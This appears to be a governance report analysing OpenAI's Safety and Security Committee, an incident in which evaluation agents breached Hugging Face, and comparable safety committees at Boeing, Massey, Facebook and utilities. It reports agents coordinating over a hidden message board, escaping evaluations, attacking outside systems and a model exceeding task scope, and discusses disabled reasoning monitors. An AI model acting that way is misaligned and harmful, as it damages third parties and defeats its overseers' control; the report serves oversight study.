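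According to Not For Private Gain, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and some 700 of them joined the attack. The agents also got into other outside systems, including those of a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) judged the immediate consequences limited but noted that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI calls the incident the most severe activity of this kind it has found from its models.

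### What the committee could have changed

It would be unfair to expect part-time directors to have stopped the evaluation on 27 June. But under a sound procedure, the on-call staff's decision would have gone to more senior people the next day, and to the committee soon afterwards if the activity continued.

The restart on 7 July is a better test of oversight. Responders had just found that someone had taken over a server the agents used, and they had known since June that agents in an evaluation had been using it improperly. They had two days to ask whether the tests should resume. The day after the restart, the agents communicated and got out again. A committee with the right to approve restarts after a serious incident could have first asked for proof that the agents could no longer do either.

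OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the agents' message board or understand its significance. But an internal team had seen messages in May, and responders had come across the message board on 27 June. If those leaders lacked this knowledge, they could hardly have passed it on to part-time directors, though another employee might have.

The committee could have acted earlier, without waiting for an incident report. Not For Private Gain quotes OpenAI's acknowledgement that the monitors that read its models' written reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". OpenAI also believes the safeguards it uses in its products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. Running the tests without these protections was a standing practice, and reviewing safety practices is the committee's job. A member could have asked which protections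 OpenAI switches off for internal tests, and what replaces them, without reading any code. Perhaps a member did ask and received a reassuring answer.

The committee's only documented role came after the attack. When OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident, it wrote that its review would have "oversight from the Safety and Security Committee". The company brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, and two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, assessed the agents' behaviour. It isn't clear whether the committee chose any of these advisers, interviewed staff without managers present, or read findings that OpenAI left out of the public version.

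The committee's members were not ideal supervisors for the part of the review covering whether anyone had told them about the earlier warnings, because that question also concerns their own performance. OpenAI's technical report concentrates on technical lessons. The company wrote that it was still separately reviewing how it responds to alignment incidents in training and testing. It conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

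Two of the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed that autumn had worked on the investigation: Tomek Korbak, who was METR's technical contact, and Mikita Balesni. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was developing its internal policies for the investigation as it went along. A committee overseeing that investigation should have wanted to hear the reasons for the dismissals, whatever they were. It is not known whether the committee heard them before the researchers wrote to it.

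### The release of Astra

The summer's other large decisions concerned Astra, the model OpenAI was preparing to launch. OpenAI postponed the launch after the attack, although Mowshowitz writes in *What Happened* that Astra was not directly involved. He counts the postponement among several precautions that required some sacrifice from the company.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September. Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a limited group of testers would be able to use the model's full power. OpenAI had released Astra by 4 September, about a month after pausing it, according to *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (Fadilpašić, 2026).

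One would hope to find a delay, a condition on access and a real cost in a safety committee's records, but public accounts describe these as OpenAI's decisions and leave the committee's part unclear. The SSC may have insisted on the delay, approved a plan that managers brought to it, or heard about the decision afterwards. Kolter testified before any of this happened, so his testimony can't clarify the committee's role.

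OpenAI had not updated its Preparedness Framework in time, so it was deciding what was safe enough and whether to launch at nearly the same time. If the SSC must approve important safety decisions, it should have approved both, and there should be a record of those approvals. They would have come before Christiano joined on 9 September.

Later that month, OpenAI decided not to release its next Astra model. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reported that the new agent had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. Managers may have made this decision rather than the newly strengthened committee, even though holding back a release is the committee's clearest power, because managers had stopped a model themselves before. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a long-running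 model after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. The company added new tests and monitoring before it restored limited access.

Managers' caution is good for safety, but it makes the committee harder to judge. The most informative case would be one where managers wanted to launch, the SSC said no, and the managers delayed the launch. Kolter's two formal requests may be such cases, but nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

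### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The SSC depends on OpenAI's testers, so it has a stake in the dispute over whether the company disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The Financial Times reported that it had. In an article based on that report, Constantin wrote that nobody appeared to have lost a job and that senior staff in other teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI denied the next day that it had disbanded the team. A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin published the denial and admitted that the outlet should have sought comment first. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

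Both accounts describe senior staff responsible for separate subjects, and they differ mostly on whether these people still form a team. The important question for the committee is whether anyone below it considers the risks together, because an agent that is good at hacking and tends to ignore instructions is more dangerous than either problem suggests on its own. Constantin wrote that no single team now had a view of all the risks. Jain may have one, in which case the committee depends heavily on one manager.

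If the Financial Times had the date right, the team was dissolved after both the Hugging Face attack and its disclosure, so the reorganisation cannot have caused either. The *OpenAI Report Card* would then be wrong to place the dissolution right before the incident. But the reorganisation happened while the SSC was overseeing the review. It changed who assesses catastrophic risk, which is a change in safety practice, so the committee should have examined it beforehand. As Constantin reports them, neither account establishes whether the committee did so.

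### Outside assessors as a source for the committee

Outside assessors could give the committee a way to check what managers tell it. In September, OpenAI set out four areas and seven principles for their work, including time for the company to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four organisations that would work inside the company.

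The SSC should have been asking some of their questions since July. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can set its own priorities within the agreed limits. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to assess whether training rewarded models for working against their developers, whether models have tried to do so during internal use, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

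The terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

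An employee who thinks a manager is hiding something is unlikely to use a channel that involves the company. Internal messages would also have been valuable, because some staff knew about the early warnings about Hugging Face long before leaders understood them. Assessors who can see only test results and selected records might miss the next such case.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's rules on publication. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from a report, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

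These rules are reasonable for a public report, but the SSC needs more information than the public. Its members can already see confidential information, so they should receive the findings without redactions. The quoted terms restrict publication but leave open whether Apollo may brief the committee privately. The part of OpenAI's protocols on oversight and dispute resolution is the natural place to provide for such briefings.

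Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, is a weaker source for this purpose because its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. The arrangement may well make the models safer, but the committee would learn of Goodfire's findings largely from the people the committee oversees.

Reports that arrive after four months also can't replace prompt notice of incidents. OpenAI has promised clearer procedures for notifying people of incidents in tests run by outside organisations. With almost no extra work, it could use those procedures to notify the SSC of serious incidents.

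### The annual mission report

Paragraph 17 of the memorandum requires the PBC to publish a report at least once a year on its progress toward the mission, which would be an obvious place to explain what the committee does. The restructuring closed in late October 2025, so the first report seems to have been due by late October 2026. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published one.

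The company could argue that a report on its first year may follow after the year ends, as financial accounts usually do. That is a fair reason for a delay of a few weeks but a poor one for a delay of many months. The attorney general could settle this by agreeing on a fixed date with OpenAI.

Even a report published on time might reveal little about the SSC, because the requirement covers progress toward the mission and does not specifically include the committee's work. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to report when and how the committee used its authority, what staff and money it had, and how it learned of and responded to incidents. It also wants specific numbers on resources so that readers can compare years.

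The PBC writes this report, so the company would be describing the committee that supervises it. It would have little reason to mention a dispute it lost or a warning it failed to pass on. A developer setting up a similar committee should have the committee write its own section, and let managers change it only to correct factual errors or remove secrets.

### Three explanations and the documents that could decide

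The explanation of the Hugging Face incident most favourable to the SSC is that it worked within its remit. The committee's clearest power is to halt releases, and the research model behind much of the attack was never going to be released. Kolter's testimony suggests that when the committee reviewed releases, it examined the evidence and sometimes made managers wait. When Christiano joined, he wrote that other members' seriousness about the risks had encouraged him, though he was only starting to work with them.

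This is a defence against the charge that the committee failed to halt something. It is a weaker defence against the charge that the committee failed at oversight, because oversight covers how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, and the security of a test environment for hacking agents is surely a safety and security practice.

Another possibility is that nobody told the committee. OpenAI's account makes this quite likely for May and June, when the leaders responsible for incidents had not understood the warnings. Not being told is a weaker excuse after 5 July, when responders had found a serious compromise. If managers knew of the compromise and restarted the evaluations without telling the committee, they did something the committee should have prohibited in advance.

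The committee may also have been told something about the problem but lacked the capacity to act. Directors with other jobs and, as far as outsiders can tell, no staff of their own might not have seen why a short note about a compromised server mattered. Kolter would have understood the note, but he would have needed time and a technical team to challenge management's view that the problem was fixed.

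These explanations can all be partly true. From the public evidence, it seems most plausible that the committee was reasonably active on releases but knew too little about internal testing. Poor reporting would explain why the warnings did not reach the committee, and its members may have lacked the capacity to look for them. A few documents could confirm or disprove this account.

| Document | What it would help decide |
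|---|---|
| Notices of incidents sent to SSC members from May to July 2026 | Whether the committee knew of the warnings before the restart on 7 July |
| SSC minutes and papers for the same months | Whether members discussed the isolation of test environments, and what they asked for |
| The 2024 written consent and the approval-right contract | Whether managers needed the committee's approval to restart the evaluations |
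| The committee's requests for staff or technical help, and the replies | Whether it lacked capacity, and whether it had tried to get more |
| The SSC's instructions for the Hugging Face review, and the full findings | How independent the review was, and whether it examined the committee's own part |
| Records of the two formal delays and of the Astra decision | Whether the committee overruled managers or approved what they already planned |

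The attorneys general are the outsiders best placed to ask for these papers. They should start with the notices, which would be short and need not contain trade secrets. An email to Kolter on 5 July about a compromised server would rule out the explanation that nobody told the committee. If there was no such email, the minutes might still show that members learned of the compromise at a meeting or by telephone. There may be few minutes, though, if the committee does much of its work through informal requests, as Kolter's phrase "sort of formally" suggests.

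## How board safety committees have worked in other industries

OpenAI's committee is just over two years old, and most of its record is private. Mining companies, aircraft makers and electric utilities have had board safety committees for longer, and lawsuits have made some of their board papers public. Massey Energy and Boeing each had a safety committee at the time of a disaster.

### Delaware's duty to monitor risk

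Directors of a Delaware company must make a good-faith effort to stay informed about its most serious risks, above all the risk that it will break the law. Lawyers call this the Caremark duty, after a 1996 court decision. Stockholders enforce it through a derivative suit, in which they sue the directors on the company's behalf and the company receives any damages.

A board can breach the duty by having no system for reporting risks to it, or by having one and consciously ignoring it. Either way, the stockholders must show that the directors knew they were neglecting their duty, and even gross negligence isn't enough. *In re Massey Energy Company Derivative and Class Action Litigation* (Strine, 2011), a decision of Delaware's Court of Chancery, quotes the Caremark decision's description of such a claim as "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

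Blue Bell, the ice-cream maker, is the best-known example of a company whose board had no system for monitoring safety. Three people died in a listeria outbreak in early 2015, and the company recalled all its products, stopped production at every plant and laid off over a third of its workforce, according to Foley & Lardner's *Delaware Supreme Court’s Marchand Decision Creates Challenges for Directors of Food and Beverage Companies*. A lower court dismissed a stockholder's lawsuit, but Strine, by then Delaware's chief justice, reversed the dismissal in June 2019 in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (Strine, 2019).

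According to JD Supra's summary of the ruling, Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee before the outbreak, no regular process for hearing about food safety from managers, and no schedule for discussing it. The company had nominally met federal monitoring requirements, but the court did not accept this as evidence of monitoring by the board. The court's test, quoted in Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019), is whether the board tried to stay informed about a compliance issue "intrinsically critical to the company's business operation". By the same reasoning, publishing a safety framework because SB 53 requires one does not show that an AI developer's board oversees safety.

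Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The stockholders' complaint, published by the New York State Comptroller, alleged that Boeing's board had no tools for monitoring airplane safety until 2019. In September 2021 the Court of Chancery allowed most of the case to proceed. According to The D&O Diary (2021), the court found that the stockholders had sufficiently alleged that the board had no safety oversight mechanism before the first crash and ignored warning signs before the second. The claims against Boeing's officers failed, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*.

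The directors settled before trial. Under the settlement, which the court approved in March 2022, Boeing received $237.5 million and changed its governance. The changes included an independent Aerospace Safety Committee, at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separate people as chief executive and chair of the board (Zurn 2026, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*). The chief aerospace safety officer also had to report to the committee (Lieff Cabraser, *The Boeing Company Shareholder Derivative Litigation*).

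Both rulings decided only that a case could go ahead, not that any director was liable. But *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) places the Boeing ruling in a series of cases in which independent directors faced possible personal liability after product-safety disasters. A board can greatly reduce that risk by forming a committee, scheduling its meetings and keeping minutes, but these steps may do much less to protect the people who use the product.

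### Massey's committee before the 2010 mine explosion

On 5 April 2010 an explosion at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners and injured two, according to the federal Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA). Massey's board already had a safety committee. A 2008 settlement had required the board to form one after stockholders accused its directors of letting the company break mine safety and environmental laws.

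The committee had to report to the board every quarter on compliance with mine safety law. Massey Energy's *Definitive Additional Materials* describe a separate group of top managers, chaired by the chief operating officer, that reviewed new violations every week and decided what to do about them.

The committee also had almost the same members as the board. Massey Energy's *Definitive Proxy Statement* for the 2010 annual meeting shows that eight of the nine directors belonged to it, one of them because of another post. The exception was Don Blankenship, the chief executive and chair. Massey's president was a member, so the committee included a manager whose work it was reviewing.

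Some members knew mining well. The chair had run a coal company, and another member was a mining engineer and former federal mine safety commissioner. But that second member had also been Massey's interim chief operating officer and later its paid consultant. Massey's case for a third member was weaker. It cited his seats on the boards of an art museum, a crime-prevention group and a chamber of commerce as evidence of his "extensive safety and public policy expertise".

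The information available to Massey's directors was mixed. Federal safety citations against the company rose every year from 2005 to 2009, when they reached 10,653. But the directors attributed the rise to stricter enforcement across the industry, and Massey's violations per inspection day were close to the industry average. The company also told investors that it had lost less time to accidents than the industry average in 17 of the previous 19 years.

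Time lost to injuries is a poor guide to the risk of an explosion because it mostly reflects common injuries, and a company-wide average can easily obscure one dangerous mine. An investigation commissioned by West Virginia's governor blamed the Upper Big Branch mine disaster on bad ventilation, badly maintained water sprays and too little rock dust, the crushed limestone that keeps coal dust from igniting. About 79% of 1,803 dust samples taken afterwards failed to meet federal rules. Inspectors had cited the mine over its ventilation plan every month in 2009, and had ordered miners out over serious repeated violations at nearly 19 times the national rate.

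An AI committee could make the same mistake with a figure like the share of harmful requests the company's models refuse. That share could rise every quarter while one test environment remained poorly isolated. Members should also ask for the worst result in each category and for separate measures of the rare failures that could cause a catastrophe.

Strine thought the stockholders' claims would probably survive a motion to dismiss. He found it plausible that the independent directors had performed their oversight duties without serious effort, since they left Blankenship in charge while he fought the regulators and violations mounted. No court decided whether they had breached their duty. The stockholders lost their right to sue on Massey's behalf when it was sold to a competitor, and the Court of Chancery dismissed the claims in 2017, according to Potter Anderson's *In re Massey Energy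 Co. Derivative and Class Action Litig*.

A committee that can only report to the board depends on the board to confront the chief executive. Its charter could require the full board to hold a recorded vote on management's response whenever serious violations rise for, say, three quarters in a row.

### Boeing's committee before the door-plug failure

Boeing's Aerospace Safety Committee was much better designed than Massey's. All its members were independent and had extensive experience in fields such as engineering, aviation or safety. It met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024, and its remit covered everything from design to delivery. The full board also discussed airplane safety at every meeting.

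Managers sent the committee reports that tracked manufacturing risks, the programme through which employees raised concerns, and the amount of work staff had to redo. They also sent reports on incidents involving aircraft in service, which they aimed to get to directors within 24 hours or as soon as practicable.

On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX at 15,000 feet. Eight people had minor injuries and the aircraft landed safely. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts from the plug so they could repair nearby rivets, and nobody had put the bolts back. The table compares what directors had heard, according to Zurn's findings, with what went wrong.

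| Subject | What Boeing's directors had heard | What happened with the door plug |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier defects | Fuselages from Spirit AeroSystems had flaws, and Boeing would set up about 12 repair stations | The fuselage arrived from Spirit with defective rivets |
| Inexperienced workers | Much of the workforce was new, and recruiting was the hardest in decades | Nobody on the job that day had experience of opening and closing door plugs |
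| Regulators' letters | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had sent letters of investigation and notices of formal action | Workers made no record of removing the bolts; the stockholders did not show that directors knew whether any of the letters concerned such records |
| Debris and tools | Debris left in aircraft exceeded Boeing's internal limit, and control of tools was weak | The stockholders alleged no connection |

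The directors knew about several of the conditions that led to the failure, but they heard about them as separate problems that managers were already working on. A director could have asked what the FAA's letters were about without any technical knowledge of door plugs, though the problems are easy to connect in hindsight.

In August 2026 Zurn, who had also decided the 2021 case, dismissed the stockholders' new suit. She found that the reports were at most "yellow flags" and that many concerned ordinary business risks. The ruling seems legally correct. If every frank report could later count as proof of bad faith, managers would have good reason to write fewer of them.

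The dismissal does not show that the committee was effective. Boeing's lawyers argued that "if everything is a red flag, then nothing is", which is a good defence in court but also describes a real problem for directors. A committee that receives dozens of warnings in the same format will struggle to tell which ones require a decision.

Boeing managers repeatedly told the board's safety committee about "stamping", in which employees wrongly certify that they have completed a manufacturing step. The managers rated the risk as moderate, analysed the causes, introduced training and simplified instructions. At the end of 2023 the problem was about as common as in 2021, and managers reported that their efforts had not yet led to meaningful improvement. Nothing in the process forced directors to choose between accepting the problem and slowing production.

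The committee also probably could not have slowed production by itself. Zurn describes its role as oversight and mentions no power to stop an assembly line or lower a production target. Its members met within a day of the accident and twice more the following week, and they took part in a factory inspection on 18 January. But it was the FAA that grounded 171 aircraft within hours and later capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month.

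Boeing's 24-hour reporting target covered significant incidents and regulatory actions, so it would not have covered a repair crew's missing paperwork. An AI developer that applied the same target only to products already on sale would miss incidents in testing, such as the ones that preceded the Hugging Face attack, so its rule should also cover near misses inside the company.

### Facebook's privacy committee

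Stockholders of Massey and Boeing obtained board committees through settlements. Facebook's committee came from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, which accused the company of violating a 2012 privacy order. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion and accept a new 20-year order.

The order protects the committee's members unusually well. They must be independent directors with relevant expertise, and a separate committee of independent directors appoints them (FTC, 2019). Facebook also had to amend its corporate charter to require the approval of two-thirds of the voting shares to remove members for their good-faith work on the committee. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive and controlling shareholder, holds less than two-thirds of the votes. JD Supra describes a somewhat stricter rule, under which removal requires both good cause and the two-thirds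 vote.

OpenAI has published no comparable protection for members of the SSC. A drafter who borrows Facebook's rule should make it also cover a refusal to renominate a member, since a controlling shareholder may find it easier to let a director's term run out than to remove the director.

The committee reviews all material privacy issues and decisions, according to the FTC's fact sheet. It has more direct power over the people who check the company, because it can remove privacy compliance officers and, with the FTC's approval, the outside assessor who measures whether Facebook is following the order. An AI committee could reasonably have the same power over outside assessors and compliance staff, though not over the researchers who build and test models.

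In May 2023 the commission alleged that Facebook, by then called Meta, had also violated the new order. Meta disputed this. The commission relied partly on weaknesses that the assessor had found in the privacy programme. The committee did not prevent a second dispute, but the arrangement gave the commission evidence that it might not otherwise have had.

### California's electric utilities

California encourages electric utilities to have board safety committees by offering a certificate that brings a financial benefit. To obtain it under section 8389 of the California Public Utilities Code, a utility must document, among other things, a board safety committee whose members have relevant safety experience, an approved plan for preventing wildfires, and an approved structure for executives' bonuses. Energy Safety's *Certificate (Formerly Safety Certification) FAQ* adds that the board must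 have a structure for reporting on safety to regulators.

The certificate lasts a year. It is worth a lot of money because, if a certified utility causes a wildfire and asks to recover the costs, regulators presume it acted reasonably unless somebody shows otherwise. Energy Safety, the state office that issues the certificates, says they do not protect a utility from liability.

Pacific Gas & Electric (PG&E) had a board safety committee during its bankruptcy, which began in January 2019 amid enormous wildfire claims and ended in July 2020. In August 2019, under a new board, its Safety and Nuclear Oversight Committee had seven members, all independent. State law gave PG&E a reason to keep the committee through the bankruptcy, because the company could not get a certificate without one. An AI developer's own promise to keep a committee would not give new owners that kind of reason.

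However, the certificate mostly shows that the committee exists. When Energy Safety (2024) certified PG&E, it said it was not affirming that the company had taken every possible step to prevent wildfires. PG&E already had the committee in 2021, when its equipment started the Dixie Fire, which burned nearly a million acres. If legislators want to reward AI developers for having safety committees, they should make the reward depend on what the committees do, as shown, for example, by records of the conditions they imposed and whether managers met them.

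### Studies of bank risk committees

Famous cases probably make committees look worse than they are, because courts and investigators rarely examine a committee until something has gone wrong. Statistical studies can also include companies where nothing went wrong. Banks are useful to study because the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required many of them, originally those with more than $10 billion in assets, to have a risk committee.

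*Why Do Bank Boards Have Risk Committees?* (Stulz, Tompkins, Williamson and colleagues, 2021) combines data on US banks with interviews about the committees' work. Many large and complex banks already had a risk committee before the law required one. Establishing a committee did not reduce a bank's risk on average. In the paper's theory, a good committee can be useful without reducing risk, because it helps a bank take the amount of risk its board has chosen, which may be more or less than it was taking before.

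*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2013) found more encouraging results using a broader measure. The study scored just over 70 large US bank holding companies on the strength of their risk management from 1995 to 2010. The score reflected how experienced the risk committee's members were and how often they met, as well as whether the bank had a chief risk officer and how senior and well paid that officer was. Shares in banks with higher scores tended to fall less on their worst days in the following year. Banks with high scores before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans during it.

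The two results are compatible, because a committee may do little on its own but more when a powerful executive gives it information. However, the second study cannot separate the committee's effect from the executive's.

Both kinds of study are also harder to interpret because companies choose their own governance. A bank may form a committee because it expects trouble, which makes committees look harmful, or out of the same caution that keeps its losses low, which makes them look better than they are. A legal requirement reduces this problem because the bank has no choice. But many of the largest banks already had committees, so the law is a better test of what committees do at smaller banks.

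The finding that bank committees did not reduce risk on average should not discourage AI developers too much, because a bank's committee serves a board that wants to take profitable risks, while the SSC's members have a duty only to the mission. There are too few leading AI developers for a similar study, so evidence about their committees will have to come from individual decisions.

### Differences at AI developers

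The Caremark duty is weaker at an AI developer than at an aircraft manufacturer or a mine, because it mainly concerns breaches of the law. Zurn distinguished sharply between legal risks, which directors may not knowingly disregard, and business risks, which courts leave to their judgment. Mines and aircraft factories operate under detailed safety rules, so a serious hazard is often a violation, but an AI developer can train a dangerous model in an insecure environment without clearly breaking any safety rule.

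SB 53 narrows this difference a little by making OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework enforceable. If OpenAI's directors knowingly ignored breaches of the framework, a stockholder could argue that they had ignored breaches of the law. As legislators write more specific rules for AI, directors will have more reason to fear oversight suits.

The duty also protects the company before the public. As Strine observed, mine safety laws exist to protect miners, but a derivative suit compensates the company for its losses. Such a suit could hardly be used to challenge the SSC's own oversight, because the nonprofit has no stockholders to bring it.

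Much is now public about what Boeing's committee read because stockholders used their legal right to inspect company records. An investor in OpenAI's PBC has no obvious right to the SSC's papers, because the committee belongs to the nonprofit, so its work may stay hidden even after a serious accident.

Outside regulators also do more in the older industries. The FAA could ground Boeing's aircraft, and federal inspectors could order Massey's miners out of a dangerous area. US AI developers need no comparable approval from a regulator before they release a model, so more depends on whether the safety committee can block the release. On paper, the SSC's power to halt releases is stronger than any power in the court's accounts of the Massey and Boeing committees.

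AI committees also have less time. Boeing's directors could follow the same stamping problem from 2021 to 2023 because the company was still building the same aircraft. An AI developer may replace its main model several times in that period. When an AI committee accepts a plan to fix a problem, it should therefore set a deadline for proving that the fix works, and decide in advance which release to delay if the deadline is missed.

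## What OpenAI's restructuring changed for its committee

When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the SSC kept its chair, its place under the nonprofit's board and its power to stop a release. Most of the changes affected the organisation around it. The nonprofit gave up direct management of the business, the limit on investors' profits was removed, and two attorneys general gained the right to advance notice of certain changes. Comparing only the committee's own powers before and after would suggest a slight gain.

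OpenAI first proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the business, then adopted a less drastic change. The outcome is clearly better than that proposal but in most respects weaker than the structure OpenAI already had. Another company's restructuring is also best compared with the structure it replaces, because a company can make almost any outcome look generous by proposing a worse one first.

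### From the first plan to the final agreements

Since 2019, OpenAI's nonprofit board had controlled the for-profit company, and investors could earn only a limited return. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review on 9 October 2024 after news that OpenAI wanted to change this structure.

OpenAI published its plan on 27 December 2024. A new PBC would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business", while the nonprofit would hire staff for charitable work in areas such as health care, education and science. As Not For Private Gain pointed out, the nonprofit would have had no more say over the PBC than any other minority stockholder. The plan left no obvious place for the SSC. A committee of the nonprofit's board would no longer have overseen the business, and members of a similar committee at the PBC would have had to balance safety against profit.

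In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), dated 15 May, accused the petitioners of "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus. But OpenAI had already abandoned the central part of its plan on 5 May, when it announced that the nonprofit would keep control of the PBC. The Delaware Department of Justice attributes that change to "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and Bonta.

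The May announcement also ended the limit on investors' profits. Altman, quoted in Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era*, said the limit had made sense when one company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not "in a world of many great AGI companies".

Negotiations over the details took another five months. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*, Delaware seldom intervenes in a company's charter like this, and such cases usually involve nonprofit hospitals. Jennings hired a New York law firm and the investment bank Moelis & Company. In September 2025, after reports that ChatGPT had encouraged suicides, both attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's board that the company's charitable mission required it to deploy AI safely.

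Bonta's office and OpenAI signed the memorandum on 27 October. Jennings announced Delaware's statement of no objection the next day, and OpenAI completed the restructuring. Microsoft, which could also have blocked the deal, agreed to it in return for new partnership terms and a stake worth about $135 billion. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions to the two attorneys general, most of which appear in both the memorandum and the statement.

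### The committee before and after

The table includes the December 2024 plan because many assessments of the outcome use it as their starting point.

| | Before the restructuring | December 2024 plan | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the business | The nonprofit's board, down to the level of management | The PBC's own board | The PBC's board, whose members the OpenAI Foundation appoints and can remove |
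| Decisions the mission governs | All | None; at best, directors would balance it against profit | Safety and security issues; directors balance it against other interests elsewhere |
| Where the committee sits | On the nonprofit's board | Not stated | On the nonprofit's board, with a chair who is not a PBC director |
| What it can stop | A release, according to OpenAI's own announcements | Not stated | A release, under agreements with two states |
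| Limit on investors' profits | Yes, at up to 100 times the investment | Not mentioned | None |
| Who hears of changes to its authority | No published duty to tell anyone | Not stated | California's attorney general, in advance; Delaware's hears of significant governance changes |

The most important change is that the mission-only duty now applies only to safety and security issues. Not For Private Gain noted in May 2025 that the old for-profit company's operating agreement put the mission ahead of profit in everything the company did. A director could therefore cite the mission when arguing about prices, a partnership or fundraising, as well as about a dangerous model.

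Suppose the PBC wants to redesign ChatGPT so that people spend more time using it, and some staff think this would be bad for users. Under the old structure, the directors had to ask whether the redesign would benefit humanity. The PBC's board can now weigh the harm to users against the extra revenue, unless somebody successfully argues that the harm is a safety issue. The lack of a proper definition of "safety and security" mattered much less when the mission governed all decisions, whether or not they concerned safety.

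The mission still affects some other decisions indirectly. Paragraph 7 of the California Attorney General's memorandum requires the Foundation's written approval before the PBC takes any of six kinds of action:

- amending its corporate governance guidelines
- amending the article of its certificate that contains its mission
- agreeing to a liquidation event, such as a sale of the company, or selling material assets
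- issuing more Class N stock
- creating other stock that can vote on the election of directors, with exceptions for one existing class
- amending its certificate or bylaws in a way that particularly harms the holder of Class N stock

The Foundation's directors owe their duty to the mission, so they must apply it when they decide whether to approve changes to the company's structure. They can also replace PBC directors who neglect the mission. Not For Private Gain therefore slightly understates the mission's reach when its comparison table gives "otherwise no" for whether the mission comes first outside safety and security. But the Foundation's directors make these decisions only occasionally, and the redesign of ChatGPT would not be one of them.

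The nonprofit also lost a special claim over AGI. Altman had told Congress in 2023 that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern", and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not cover them. If the nonprofit had decided that selling AGI was bad for humanity, it could have kept the technology off the market. Not For Private Gain says this is no longer the case and calls the change "a poignant loss". According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first.

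A halt by the SSC may therefore come too late if another company already has the technology. The committee could use its approval right over the PBC's actions to try to stop the PBC from handing over a model, but it has no authority over what Microsoft does afterwards. A committee at a developer with a large commercial partner should have a say before the partner receives a model, and should read the partnership contract to find out what the partner can demand.

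The committee gained a little from the memorandum, which mostly preserves powers it already had. The new terms require the committee's chair to stay off the PBC's board but let the chair observe its meetings, impose a strict duty on the PBC's directors when they deal with safety, and allow outside officials to object if OpenAI breaks its promises.

Before the restructuring, the committee belonged to the board that ran the whole enterprise, so managers who defied it were defying their own board. Managers now answer to a different board, and the committee has to rely on its contract.

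### New pressures on the people around the committee

PBC directors have a new reason to consider stockholders' wishes. According to Not For Private Gain, stockholders other than the Foundation can help remove a PBC director by a two-thirds vote, though they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The PBC's board has nine directors, so the limit is three.

Stockholders' power to remove PBC directors by a two-thirds vote is limited. If votes matched the stakes at closing, stockholders other than the Foundation and Microsoft had 47% and would need one of the two to reach two-thirds. The Foundation would also choose the replacement. A removed director would keep any seat on the nonprofit's board and on the SSC, so stockholders cannot use this vote to change the committee's membership. They could still use it to warn PBC directors who side with the committee too often.

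The Foundation's protection against such a vote shrinks as the PBC issues new shares. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026. Not For Private Gain estimates that if all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22%.

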